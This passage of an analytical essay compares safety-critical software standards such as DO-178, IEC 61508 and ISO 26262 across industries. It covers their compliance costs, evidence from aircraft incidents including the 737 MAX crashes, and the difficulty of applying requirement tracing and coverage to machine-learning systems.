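ISO 26262 defines a hazard as the result of a malfunction, which is behavior its designers did not intend. Van Eikema Hommes notes that this definition can miss accidents in which every component works as specified but the combination is unsafe. The cruise control on the exit is close to such a case, because the radar is limited but not broken. Ross likewise says the standard excludes functions that are dangerous even when they work correctly. ISO later covered such functions in a separate standard, ISO 21448, and has since published ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial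 intelligence in road vehicles.

The first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second, published in December 2018 (Validas, *What Is ISO 26262?*), added trucks, buses and motorcycles. *History of ISO 26262* (McLellan, 2018) describes a new part on semiconductors as the big change for chip companies. A manager from one of those companies sat on the committee. A third edition is in preparation.

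### Process plants

IEC 61511, from 2003, stayed closest to IEC 61508. Wilson and Black say its drafters changed the terminology so that people in process plants would understand it, but kept the structure and concepts. The same IEC subcommittee is responsible for both standards, according to the 61508 Association.

The drafters disagreed more about the standard's scope. Some wanted it to cover equipment that protects the environment or the company's own property as well as people. They thought this would create a larger market for equipment with defined integrity levels and so reduce its price. Others considered the protection of property an internal matter for each company.

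According to *Safety management in process industries* (Martinez, Juel and Fjelldalen, 2005), an article from the equipment maker ABB, IEC 61508 applies to companies that make components, and IEC 61511 to those that combine them into safety systems or operate the plant. Only SILs 1 to 3 are relevant in this industry, and SIL 3 functions normally make up less than 15% of the total.

The most important concession in IEC 61511 is "prior use". A plant may choose a sensor or valve that was not developed to IEC 61508 if the plant has documented evidence that the device worked well in similar conditions. This is less demanding than the "proven in use" route in IEC 61508. It suits a refinery with decades of maintenance records for the same valve, but would be risky for complicated software, whose record may be poor evidence of how it will handle new inputs. IEC 61511 therefore does not allow prior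 use for controllers that users can program without restriction, and these must meet IEC 61508.

### Machinery, railways and medical devices

Machine builders can use either IEC 62061, which has SILs, or ISO 13849-1, which grew out of an older European standard that sorted control systems by their design. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a to e, with e corresponding to SIL 3. It also includes standard designs, so a small company can avoid much of the reliability modelling.

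ISO and the IEC tried to merge the two standards in the early 2010s. They gave up after a few years and published separate new editions, the IEC in 2021 and ISO in 2023. Companies had built their tools and training around one standard or the other, so many probably had little to gain from a merger. The disagreement left manufacturers with a choice of standards instead of one weak compromise.

EN 50128, the railway software standard from the European committee CENELEC, kept SIL 4. It marks some techniques as mandatory, a grade that the tables of IEC 61508 do not have, and prohibits one person from combining certain project roles. SIL 1 and SIL 2 share one list of techniques, and SIL 3 and SIL 4 share another. This simplified the levels by making some of the lower ones stricter. In 2023 CENELEC replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716, which covers software on trains as well as in signalling.

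IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, is more distant from IEC 61508. It assigns software to one of three classes, depending on whether a failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. The original 2006 edition required companies to assume the software would fail, so they could not lower its class by claiming that failure was unlikely, though they could by adding hardware that limited the harm. The standard prescribes activities such as risk management and testing, but gives no failure rates or graded list of techniques. It refers readers to IEC 61508 for good methods and adds that other approaches may work equally well.

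### Whether the sectors weakened the standard

| Standard | Main change from IEC 61508 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D, where IEC 61508 does so only at SIL 4 | Stricter |
| ISO 26262 | Lets two ASIL B parts meet an ASIL D requirement | Looser |
| ISO 26262 | Treats the vehicle function itself as safety-related | Merely different |
| IEC 61511 | Accepts equipment on evidence of prior use | Looser |
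| IEC 62061 | Leaves out SIL 4 | Merely different |
| ISO 13849-1 | Uses its own levels and standard designs | Merely different |
| EN 50128 | Makes some techniques mandatory | Stricter |
| IEC 62304 | Has no failure rates or graded list of techniques | Looser |

The sector standards loosened some requirements and tightened others, even within ISO 26262. If industries had simply used the adaptations to escape expensive requirements, nearly every change would have been looser. Several of the looser changes reflect a real difference between sectors, such as a new car model lacking the maintenance records that a refinery has.

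The number of people a single failure could kill explains part of the pattern, since railways kept the top level and machinery dropped it. How closely authorities check a product before use explains less. Railway authorities normally approve signalling before trains depend on it, but regulators also examine many medical devices before sale, yet IEC 62304 leaves the choice of techniques open. Half a dozen standards are too few to establish what caused the pattern.

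Those who say sector standards made IEC 61508 usable have the better case overall. A carmaker that could not apply the original standard would have had to invent its own interpretation, which an outsider would have struggled to check. But the critics are right about controllability and decomposition. Controllability lets a company do less work based on a judgement about drivers, and decomposition does so based on a judgement about independence. The company makes these judgements early and may never test them thoroughly.

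Independent reviewers are supposed to catch poor judgements. ISO 26262 requires more independence at higher ASILs, but the reviewers can work for the same company. Van Eikema Hommes doubts they would help much, because people far enough from a project to be independent may not understand it well enough to find the problems. The study suggests it might be more effective to rely on the engineering team to follow good practice throughout, but then nobody would notice when a team had convinced itself that a convenient rating was correct.

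### The legal status of ISO 26262

American law does not require a carmaker to follow ISO 26262. *Systems and Software Engineering Standards for the Automotive Domain*, a presentation by D'Ambrosio, a General Motors engineer, calls it "a standard, not a regulation". Carmakers must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, but they certify their own compliance and need no equivalent of a type certificate. NHTSA can act later if a vehicle has a safety defect.

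The federal standards also work differently from ISO 26262. By law they must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", so NHTSA usually specifies a test that a vehicle either passes or fails. The National Academies explain that NHTSA does not prescribe how companies design their electronics or analyse their safety. ISO 26262 is mostly about design and safety analysis and has no comparable final test, so NHTSA would find it difficult to turn into a federal standard even if it wanted to.

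After complaints about cars that accelerated unexpectedly, the National Academies recommended that NHTSA become more involved in industry's work on standards. NHTSA's *Request for Comment on Automotive Electronic Control Systems Safety and Security* (2014) described the agency's research and its progress in examining whether vehicle electronics needed safety standards. The research goals included strengthening voluntary standards and studying whether minimum requirements were feasible. NHTSA has not made ISO 26262 compulsory.

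European countries, Japan and many others use vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. Under these, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulations on braking and steering require the manufacturer to document the safety concept of complex electronic systems and show how they behave when something fails. A company can use its ISO 26262 work as evidence, but the regulations do not require it to follow the standard. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, does require the people who assess a system's safety to be competent in ISO 26262.

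The car standard therefore has weaker government backing than the aircraft one, especially in the United States, where a company can sell a car without showing its hazard ratings to anyone in government. Yet Automotive IQ's *Car safety* says that manufacturers were quick to adopt ISO 26262 although no government had demanded it. That claim is a trade publication's impression, and adopting a standard can mean anything from following every requirement to borrowing its vocabulary. But it still counts against the idea that companies will follow a demanding standard only when a regulator can keep their product off the market.

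## What compliance costs and why companies accepted it

Carmakers adopted ISO 26262 without a regulator requiring it, which would be easy to explain if the standard cost them little. DO-178 and IEC 61508 are reputed to be very expensive, but the evidence is thin for standards that have been in use for decades. No company seems to have published accounts comparing the cost of developing the same software with and without either standard. Most public figures come from consultants and suppliers, who may exaggerate the cost if they sell a way to reduce it, or understate it to attract newcomers. The best government source is a large survey, but it collected people's opinions rather than their employers' accounts.

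### The cost of a line of airborne code

The most detailed figures for DO-178B come from an industry report on aircraft radios. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) reproduces the report's estimates of lines of code per developer per day at each level. The estimates are low because they include the time spent on planning, reviewing and testing.

| Level | Lines of code per day | Days of work per 1,000 lines |
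|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 83–333 |
| B | 8–20 | 50–125 |
| C | 15–40 | 25–67 |
| D | 25–64 | 16–40 |

The report describes these figures as "industry experience", and its other cost models give lower estimates. Koopman adds that good teams write up to 16 lines a day of solid software for important systems that do not endanger life. That rate is within the range for Level B, so a company that already wrote software of this quality might find Level B little more expensive.

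*What is the Development Effort?*, a page by the engineering consultancy Solcept, gives 400 to 2,500 hours per 1,000 lines for Levels A and B, and 125 to 500 hours for Levels C and D. Solcept calculated these hours from Koopman's figures, so they are not independent confirmation. It also applies them to IEC 61508, although the original report was about aircraft.

Suppliers also estimate the cost in dollars. In Aviation Today's *DO-178C*, Real-Time Innovations, which sells communication software with certification evidence, puts it at about $100 per line of code in some cases. Solcept cites a range of $25 to $100 per line from Coverity, which sells tools for checking code. Real-Time Innovations and Coverity both stood to gain from a high figure, but $100 is plausible for Level A. If an engineer's day costs $1,200, a line costs $100 at 12 lines a day and $400 at three.

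Estimates differ most on how much each level adds. Solcept passes on two from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, apparently from the same report that Koopman used. Hilderman, in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, gives lower ones, based on his consultancy's work with avionics companies:

| Step | Rockwell Collins | Hilderman | Implied by lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | 54% more | 35% more | 60–67% more |
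| C to B | 43% more | 10% more, according to Solcept | 88–100% more |
| B to A | – | "quite minor" | 67–167% more |

The last column compares the slow ends of the ranges, then the fast ends. At the slow end, for example, a developer writes eight lines a day at Level B and three at Level A, so each Level A line takes 167% more effort.

Hilderman's cost figures are hard to reconcile. He says Level D software costs 15% more than ordinary commercial software of medium quality. If Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D, it costs about 55% more than ordinary software, yet he also says DO-178C adds 25% to 40% overall. Rockwell Collins thought DO-178B added at least 75% to 150%.

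The step from Level B to Level A matters most for the argument about consensus committees because it adds MC/DC. Hilderman thinks the step costs little because the extra reliability has to come mainly from duplicated hardware. Level A adds few objectives and most avionics code is simple, which partly supports his view.

The lines-per-day figures suggest a much bigger difference, but they compare different software. Level A includes flight controls, which would probably take longer to write under any standard. To settle the question, a company would have to develop the same program to both levels, and it has no commercial reason to do that.

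### Where the effort goes

Writing the code is a small part of the work. Aviation Week's *While It Might Take Only One Man-Year* reports that code that one person writes in a year could need another six to ten person-years to complete Level A certification, depending on how well the engineers know DO-178B. Writing would then be about 9% to 14% of the total. The rest includes plans and records as well as testing and review. Hilderman says only that verification takes a larger share at Level A than at Level C.

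The government survey gives a better idea of which requirements companies found expensive. By the late 1990s the FAA had received many complaints about the cost of software approval, and it commissioned an independent team to investigate. At the team's first workshop, people from industry and government raised more than 200 concerns. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, then surveyed over 400 people in the American industry, and 300 replied. The sample was not random because there was no list of everyone who worked with DO-178B.

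| Activity | Called the cost substantial | Said their company would do as much, or almost as much, if DO-178B did not require it |
|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 67.5% | 24% |
| Tracing requirements to code and tests | 55% | 66% |
| Independent checks | 47% | 58.5% |
| Qualifying software tools | 36% | At most 37% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

Only people with Level A experience were asked about MC/DC. Of these, 7% called its cost nearly prohibitive, and 71% said their company would do substantially less of it, or none, if free to choose. Yet nearly half considered it at least somewhat valuable, and several said it became cheaper once they had tools to help. The closest thing to a measurement of its cost comes from the HETE-2 satellite, where coverage work took 40% of testing time.

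Some of the cost came from how officials applied DO-178B. More than half of the respondents had been made to update documents late in a project even though the changes did not affect safety or maintenance, and in most of these cases the updates delayed approval. Of those who had worked with one of the FAA's private designees, 15% reported major rework because a new designee disagreed with the previous one. Hayhurst and colleagues concluded that FAA offices were creating unnecessary costs by interpreting the requirements inconsistently. But they also found that many applicants misunderstood what DO-178B required, and two-thirds of respondents did not think it demanded too much data.

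Companies have since found ways to reduce the cost. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, reports that Airbus and Dassault replaced some testing with mathematical proof. This saved money particularly when they changed software later, because they could rerun the proofs instead of rewriting and repeating the tests. Rockwell Collins saved money by using models to find mistakes in the requirements before testing began. The study still describes the cost of following DO-178B as "generally high".

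### The burden of IEC 61508

There is even less financial evidence for IEC 61508. *Collected stopgap measures* counts almost 60 required software documents, but that number is a poor measure of cost, since one document might be a page long and another several hundred. Certification companies also do not seem to publish fees that would allow a comparison.

Two companies described what adoption involved, though neither gave a total cost. According to Charnock, the contractor AMEC rewrote its engineering procedures, produced design guides and standard forms, built spreadsheets, bought failure-rate data and trained its engineers. AMEC expected to save money because a risk-based method would show where a plant needed expensive protection and where it did not.

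The other company was Ciba Specialty Chemicals, which had a large site in Bradford. Beale and Dunford's *Implementation of the IEC61508 Standard on a Chemical Plant Upgrade Project* reports that Ciba's existing arrangements for protection systems were often difficult to audit and did not cover the systems' whole life. Ciba tried the standard on one project and then adopted it for all relevant new projects on the site. Safety, control and maintenance staff needed detailed training, and research chemists, production staff and senior managers needed a basic introduction. Beale and Dunford warn that a company may have to hire outside specialists for its first few projects and works efficiently only after several.

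They also report that engineers from different departments worked together from the start, found some hazards early enough to eliminate them, and finished projects sooner. However, none of Ciba's projects had needed anything above SIL 1, the lowest level. Its experience suggests that a large chemical company could afford SIL 1, but provides no evidence about the cost of SIL 3.

The strictest requirements in IEC 61508, which make it look so demanding on paper, applied to only a small part of the process industry because companies were encouraged to reduce risk in other ways. When an analysis called for SIL 3 or above, AMEC's policy was to review the plant's design and try to lower the risk by some other means. Dearden (2005) goes further in *Who's Afraid of IEC 61508/61511?*, telling plant owners that they are probably doing something wrong if they get anything above SIL 2. Both had good engineering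 reasons, since a safer process is better than a more elaborate automatic shutdown system.

Dearden, a consultant who had been an engineering manager in the chemical industry, called IEC 61508 "something of a monster". He thought companies could easily spend a great deal of time and money on it "to no good purpose", and warned them about enthusiasts who made it more complicated than necessary. But he thought a company that had followed good practice would find little wrong with its equipment. It might need better records of design decisions, changes and tests, so the extra cost would be mostly administrative.

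Certification could add to the cost. Process Engineering's *Entering a new era of functional safety* (2007) reports that certification bodies promoted certificates for individual products, although the standard required them only for programmable controllers.

Some companies may have accepted the standard without doing all the work. A director at Hima, a specialist in safety systems, told a 2007 conference that 90% to 95% of projects fell short on the document that specifies what a safety system must do. He also accused some manufacturers of abusing the rule that allows the use of equipment with a good record. His percentage is an impression, and Hima would benefit if customers became more careful. If he was roughly right, many companies that claimed to follow the standard spent less than full compliance would have cost.

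### Why companies paid

Engineers on the committees may simply have believed in careful work. The survey supports this explanation for quality assurance, traceability and independent checks, which most respondents expected their companies to continue without a rule, but counts against it for MC/DC and tool qualification. Respondents may have overestimated what their employers would continue, since they did not control the budgets. In the process industry, Clive de Salis, the first chair of the 61508 Association, said most ordinary engineers were interested in the standard, but interest at senior levels was only "luke-warm". A shared safety culture can explain why engineers proposed demanding requirements, but managers also had to agree to pay for them.

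Managers could accept the expense more easily if competitors faced it too. This explanation fits aviation well, because the authorities would not approve a rival's aircraft without similar evidence. It fits process plants less well, because AMEC hoped that IEC 61508 would help it win contracts, an advantage it could have only if some competitors had not adopted the standard.

Software assurance might also be a small part of the price of an aircraft or a refinery. If an airliner has a million lines of critical code at $100 each and the manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft, the code adds $100,000 to the cost of each, which is little for a product worth tens of millions of dollars. The share could be larger for a small manufacturer. A company that spent $10 million on 100,000 lines and sold 200 light aircraft would have to recover $50,000 from each.

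Equipment suppliers are also in a different position from aircraft manufacturers. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification had cost Rockwell Collins more than product development for the first time. The company blamed the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing connections between cockpit systems. Rockwell Collins could pass some of this cost on to its customers, but it is very unlikely to have considered certification a minor expense.

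If companies accepted strict rules because compliance was a small share of the price, there should be more resistance, and eventually some relief, where the share was large. There are signs of this for small aircraft. The *DO-178C Introduction Whitepaper* from AFuzion, Hilderman's consultancy, says the software level depends on the type of aircraft as well as the failure, and that the usual scale is for larger aircraft. A light-aircraft maker allowed a lower level for the same kind of failure would avoid some of the most expensive objectives, including MC/DC if the software would otherwise have been Level A. But a consultant's summary is weak evidence of how much relief the FAA has given, or of whether cost was the reason.

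Established companies may also have accepted a difficult standard because it keeps newcomers out. In the survey, people at companies with many DO-178B approvals attributed less cost to quality assurance than people at companies with few, perhaps because experienced companies could spread the same staff and procedures over more projects. The difference was statistically significant. People who knew DO-178B better also thought independent checks cost less. Aviation Week's range of six to ten person-years likewise depended on familiarity with the standard. In the process industry, Ron Bell, who had helped to write IEC 61508, said in 2007 that a supplier who could not show the required competence was "off the bid list".

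This is good evidence that the standards made entry harder, but it does not show that anyone wrote them for that purpose. No available committee record shows a company defending a requirement because a smaller rival could not meet it. Some established companies also complained about the cost of DO-178B, which they would have had less reason to do if they had valued it mainly as a barrier. Their advantage over new entrants probably did make them less eager to repeal the requirements once they had paid to learn them.

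Legal protection was a more explicit motive, at least for AMEC, which wanted to be able to show due diligence in court. But a standard can also be used against a company. In 2007 the safety consultant Michel Houtermans was an expert witness in three cases in which plant owners and suppliers were suing each other over compliance. He said some suppliers had won work by offering the lowest price and then did not know how to do it. These were his first such cases in 13 years, so litigation seems to have been rare when many companies were deciding whether to adopt the standard. Fear of a lawsuit may still have influenced companies that never faced one, but it probably wasn't enough by itself to persuade them.

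The best-supported explanation is that companies accepted the cost because regulators and customers wanted evidence anyway, and one agreed method was cheaper than many. Under DO-178A, companies had already learned that disagreeing with an authority late in a project was expensive. In the process industry, AMEC could use one set of records for both its clients and their regulators. Heimdahl and colleagues reviewed software standards from other safety-critical industries and found no better alternative to DO-178B, so a company that disliked it had no obvious cheaper method to propose.

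Agreeing on one method saved companies less than it could have. More than half of the respondents in the 1999 survey said there was not enough information on how to interpret DO-178B, and Rockwell Collins was still paying for differences between countries long afterwards. These problems weaken the claim that a single standard is cheap, but companies would probably have faced even more disagreement without one.

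Bell's account of IEC 61508 suggests that companies adopted the standard less readily where nobody asked for evidence, which supports this explanation. In 2007 he said that companies outside the process industries, particularly some utilities, were adopting it less widely, and he attributed this partly to their different regulators.

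## Whether the requirements made systems safer

Companies can spend heavily on requirements that do little good. Defenders of DO-178 usually answer that no airliner has crashed because software certified under the standard failed. Levy and Perl (2026) repeat this claim in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for regulating AI, and describe it as true "to date", but their source is fifteen years old.

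### What the safety record claim covers

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. He was referring to airlines and airspace that meet North American and Western European standards, and he cited no study of accident reports. Daniels made the same claim about hull losses, which are accidents that damage an aircraft beyond repair, in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014). Daniels repeated it on 26 October 2018 in a mailing-list thread, *A small taste of what we're up against*. Three days later, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after its flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

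The claim may still be true, but only because of how its supporters word it:

| Words in the claim | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| "Crash" or "hull loss" | Accidents that injure people but leave the aircraft repairable |
| "In passenger service" | Cargo, military and test flights |
| "Ascribed to" | Accidents in which investigators treated software as a lesser factor |
| "Software failure" | Software that met its requirements, even if the result was dangerous |

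The last row matters most. Daniels gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw when its software followed requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The 1993 accident killed two people and destroyed the aircraft. It does not contradict the claim, because the software met its requirements.

DO-178 is mainly about correctness. Engineers must show that the code meets the software requirements, and that these agree with the requirements for the whole system. A separate safety assessment, which has its own guidance, examines whether the system requirements are safe.

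### The Boeing 777 and the Airbus A330

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up on its own. It rose about 3,000 feet and slowed from 270 to 158 knots, while the display showed that the plane was close to both its maximum speed and a stall. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), traced the fault to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. One had failed in 2001 and was giving falsely high readings, which the software ignored. But the software did not check its record of failed parts when the unit restarted. When a second accelerometer failed in 2005, the software excluded that one and started using the first again.

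This is the closest of the three cases to an ordinary bug, since the software was supposed to use only working sensors. The supplier had developed it to DO-178A, with some of the changes then planned for DO-178B. The ATSB found that the tests followed the original requirements, which did not cover a failure followed by a restart and a second failure. Measuring structural coverage would probably not have helped, because nobody had written the missing check.

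In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly dived, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). The aircraft had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its flight computers normally averaged the first two and used the third as a check. If one of the first two suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers kept the previous value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings.

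That day one unit was sending brief false readings, and one of these, an angle of 50.6 degrees, was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. It raised the average to 26 degrees, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

Airbus had developed this software to Level 1, the strictest level in DO-178A, and had tested the design in simulators and in flight. A test flight in 1991 had exposed a problem with an earlier version of the calculation. Airbus introduced the new flaw when it corrected that problem.

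The code did what Airbus had specified. The ATSB said the flaw appeared to be a case of incomplete requirements, but thought it more useful to ask why the safety assessment had missed it. Nobody would have written a requirement about repeated false readings without already suspecting the weakness. Airbus's engineers knew that a falsely high angle reading could make the aircraft dive. They concluded that this would happen only if two units were wrong at once, and put the probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

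The event happened once in 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB considered this acceptable under the certification rules because the effect was hazardous rather than catastrophic. However, if Airbus's estimate had been right, there would have been less than a 3% chance of even one such event in that time. DO-178B later asked engineers to work out how incoming data could be wrong, but did not specify which kinds of failure to consider.

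### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor repeatedly activated a function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted activation, and had rated such an activation as "major" in normal flight. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew were wrong.

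MCAS did what its requirements specified. A "major" rating normally leads to Level C, but Level A would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the engineers would have tested the software more thoroughly against the same unsafe requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 examination by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. It also criticised how Boeing and the FAA handled the assumptions behind the design. These are mostly failures of system safety assessment, which DO-178 does not cover.

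Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the 737 MAX's display software did not meet one of its requirements. The software should have warned pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor, since it could have helped maintenance staff find the faulty sensor after an earlier flight.

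A departure from requirements therefore contributed to a hull loss in passenger service, though it did not make the aircraft dive. Anyone who repeats the safety record claim today should at least say that it covers only software failures that directly cause a crash.

### The missing link between process and reliability

Even if the claim were entirely true, it would not show that DO-178's objectives were responsible. Daniels points out that there is no public evidence of the defect rate at Level A, of any difference between the levels, or of the benefit of any one objective. He cites a study of software for the C-130J military transport in which automated code analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B.

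That finding is some evidence against the value of the levels, but it covers one aircraft, and an anomaly in the code need not cause a failure. Level A adds only MC/DC and more independent checks to Level B, so a large difference between them would have been surprising. Comparing Level A with Level D would be more useful.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, makes the broadest criticism. The committee observed that developers of dependable systems do far more reviewing, documentation and testing than other developers but use the same underlying methods, and it concluded that these methods could not dependably deliver complex applications. It wanted developers to state exactly what they claimed about a system and support the claim with evidence about the system itself, using whatever methods they chose. It also said that checking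 the evidence should cost no more than a tenth as much as producing it.

Thomas approves of these recommendations in his Gresham lecture. He sees at best a weak correlation between how companies develop software and how often it fails in service. His one exception is software mathematically proved to meet its specification and to be free of faults that could make it fail while running. Even for that software, he says, too few systems have been in service to establish the correlation. Thomas was an editor of the National Academies study, so his lecture is not independent of it.

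Both criticisms weaken the claim that DO-178 delivers a particular failure rate more than the claim that it helps. A lack of evidence that a practice works doesn't show that it is useless, but it does mean that nobody can say which of the expensive requirements are worth keeping. Daniels therefore cautions that a company that drops an objective to save money might drop one that prevents accidents.

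### Other reasons why aircraft are safe

The software fault in the 777 upset did not lead to a crash, for reasons that have little to do with DO-178. The captain took over and flew the aircraft by hand. In 1996, by contrast, false readings from blocked air-pressure sensors led to the crashes of two Boeing 757s, which killed 259 people.

Conservative design also helped. Boeing had included a function in the 777's flight computer to moderate bad data from the motion unit. Analysis and testing then suggested that such data could not occur, but Boeing kept the function, and the ATSB found that it had prevented a more severe upset.

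Maintenance also affected the outcome. The airline was allowed to keep flying with one failed accelerometer because the unit had spares. Some other airlines replaced the unit as soon as they saw a maintenance message, and an airline with that policy could have used the same faulty software for years without trouble. The paper *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* uses the 777 as an example of how a system designed to tolerate faults can also hide them.

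Finally, investigators found the fault before it caused a crash. Within a month of the upset, the FAA ordered every airline with a 777 to install a version of the software in which the fault had no effect. Part of aviation's good record therefore comes from correcting certified software after it has failed in service.

In the 2018 mailing-list thread, a contributor who signed as Martyn replied to Daniels that avionics companies have very strong economic incentives to go far beyond the standards. Rushby adds that most of these companies have long experience and a safety culture, and that aircraft designs change only gradually.

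Rushby tried to estimate how much of the work DO-178B does. He multiplied the probability that a program contains any dangerous fault by the probability that it fails if it does. From the incidents up to 2011, he thought recent software might be failing about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often. Aircraft also go through a great deal of testing as complete systems, which he thought might bring the second probability below 10⁻³. The first would then need to be only about 10⁻⁴ to give 10⁻⁷:

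10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

On these figures, following DO-178B at Level A would leave roughly one program in 10,000 with a dangerous fault. That would be impressive, but it is far from the 10⁻⁹ that the absence of crashes seems to imply. Rushby's inputs are informed guesses, so the result mainly shows how much of the safety record could be due to testing outside the standard.

### What a fair test would need

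A fair test would compare similar software developed with and without DO-178, in similar aircraft with similar crews and maintenance. It would have to count failures that pilots or backup systems caught, as well as accidents. At one failure per 10 million flight hours, each group would need 100 million hours to produce about ten failures. No regulator would approve a comparison group whose software lacked adequate assurance, and Daniels doubts that companies would release their service records or that suitable records exist.

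He suggests a smaller experiment. One team would check existing open-source software to Level D, while a second team checked the same software to Level C and then did the extra work for Levels B and A. Researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. This is feasible and would give some idea of what each level adds. It would not test the planning and requirements work that DO-178 requires before anyone writes code, or show whether the extra defects would ever have caused an accident. A difference between Levels D and C might also come from a difference in skill between the two teams.

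### Incident data for IEC 61508

The evidence for IEC 61508 is even weaker. The 34 incidents HSE studied happened before the standard existed, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of plants that adopted it.

Later accidents do not show whether IEC 61508 made plants safer either. Buncefield counts against the standard only if the depot had followed it. A fall in accidents would not count in its favour, because the law on major hazards, inspections and plant design were changing at the same time. Many plants also kept their old equipment for years, so there was no clear date for a before-and-after comparison.

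Researchers would need to know how often safety functions had to act as well as how often they failed. A thousand storage tanks like the one in the earlier example, each needing its trip once in ten years, would produce about 100 demands a year. If the trips failed on 0.5% of demands, there would be one overfill every two years, and if they failed on 5%, there would be five a year. A few years of good records could distinguish SIL 2 trips from SIL 1 trips. But a trip that works usually leaves no accident to report, so incident data alone miss most demands. Even complete records would mix software failures with sensor failures, valve failures and poor maintenance.

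### How much the service record proves

The best reply to the sceptics is that decades of safe flying are evidence, even if nobody can attribute the safety record to any one requirement. Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service in 2014. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate a billion hours in about 15 years. The original British limit for all catastrophic system failures, 10⁻⁷ per hour, would allow about 100 such failures in that time. If software had caused even ten, investigators would surely have noticed.

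This is good evidence about the whole arrangement of standards, regulators, experienced companies, backup systems and pilots, but weaker evidence about a new aircraft, because one bad design may barely change the fleet-wide average. Both 737 MAX crashes happened within two years of the model entering service.

The kinds of fault that cause incidents are more specific evidence for DO-178. Rushby found that essentially all software failures in flight came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Pilots and backup systems can rescue an aircraft from either kind of fault, so they do not easily explain why failures from programming errors are so much rarer. The simplest explanation is that companies following DO-178 are good at making code match its requirements, as the standard demands.

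Careful companies might have achieved this without the standard, and poor specifications were also the most common root cause in the incidents HSE studied, which predate IEC 61508. The missing warning on the 737 MAX is a later exception to Rushby's finding. Still, the pattern is better evidence for DO-178 than the absence of crashes is. It suggests that the standard probably reduces coding errors, and that mistakes in deciding what the software should do need a different safeguard.

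## How the avionics and functional safety committees have handled machine learning

Engineers who follow DO-178 prevent coding errors by writing detailed requirements and checking the code against them. In machine learning, nobody writes those requirements. Developers give a program many examples, and a training process adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are usually right. Aviation and functional safety committees have spent years working out what to require of such software. As of October 2026, the aviation standard is still a draft, and none of the committees has written requirements for general-purpose models.

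### Why tracing and coverage fail

Suppose a company wants a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Under DO-178C, engineers would break the task into requirements detailed enough to write code from, and all the code would trace back to them. But nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a distant aircraft looks like against a cloud, so the company trains a neural network on labelled pictures. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE's joint aviation committee on AI, explains that the machine has developed the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to what the system is supposed to do. An engineer can trace the code that multiplies the weights to a requirement, but no requirement explains why one weight among millions is 0.31 rather than 0.29.

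Structural coverage fails for a different reason. A typical network repeats the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so one picture runs nearly all of the code. Many networks also replace negative results with zero. This is a decision with a single condition, and one picture usually makes it come out both true and false many times. A single test could therefore come close to satisfying even MC/DC, and the same would be true for an untrained network with random weights. Coverage is also meant to expose code with no requirement behind it, but no individual weight in a network traces to a requirement.

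Other methods have gaps too. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur et al., 2025), a report on an American workshop, lists the lack of adequate coverage measures among the weaknesses of testing AI. Mathematical proof gives guarantees, but it is hard to apply to large networks and often cannot handle properties such as "this is an aircraft", which usually have no mathematical definition.

The network's behaviour depends on its training data. If the company's pictures include few aircraft at dusk, the network may miss them even if its code has no bugs. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

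The old methods still work for the conventional code that runs a trained network. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, describes the process in the draft aviation standard as W-shaped. Engineers design and validate the model in the first half. In the second half, they implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify the result, relying heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254.

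### The draft aviation standard

EUROCAE set up its working group on AI, WG-114, in June 2019. The group works with G-34, a committee of the engineering body SAE International. Companies, universities and regulators take part, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists chairs from Airbus and Thales. SAE Update (2024) reports that regulators including the FAA and Brazil's ANAC strongly supported the draft. The mix of members is much like that of the committees that wrote DO-178B.

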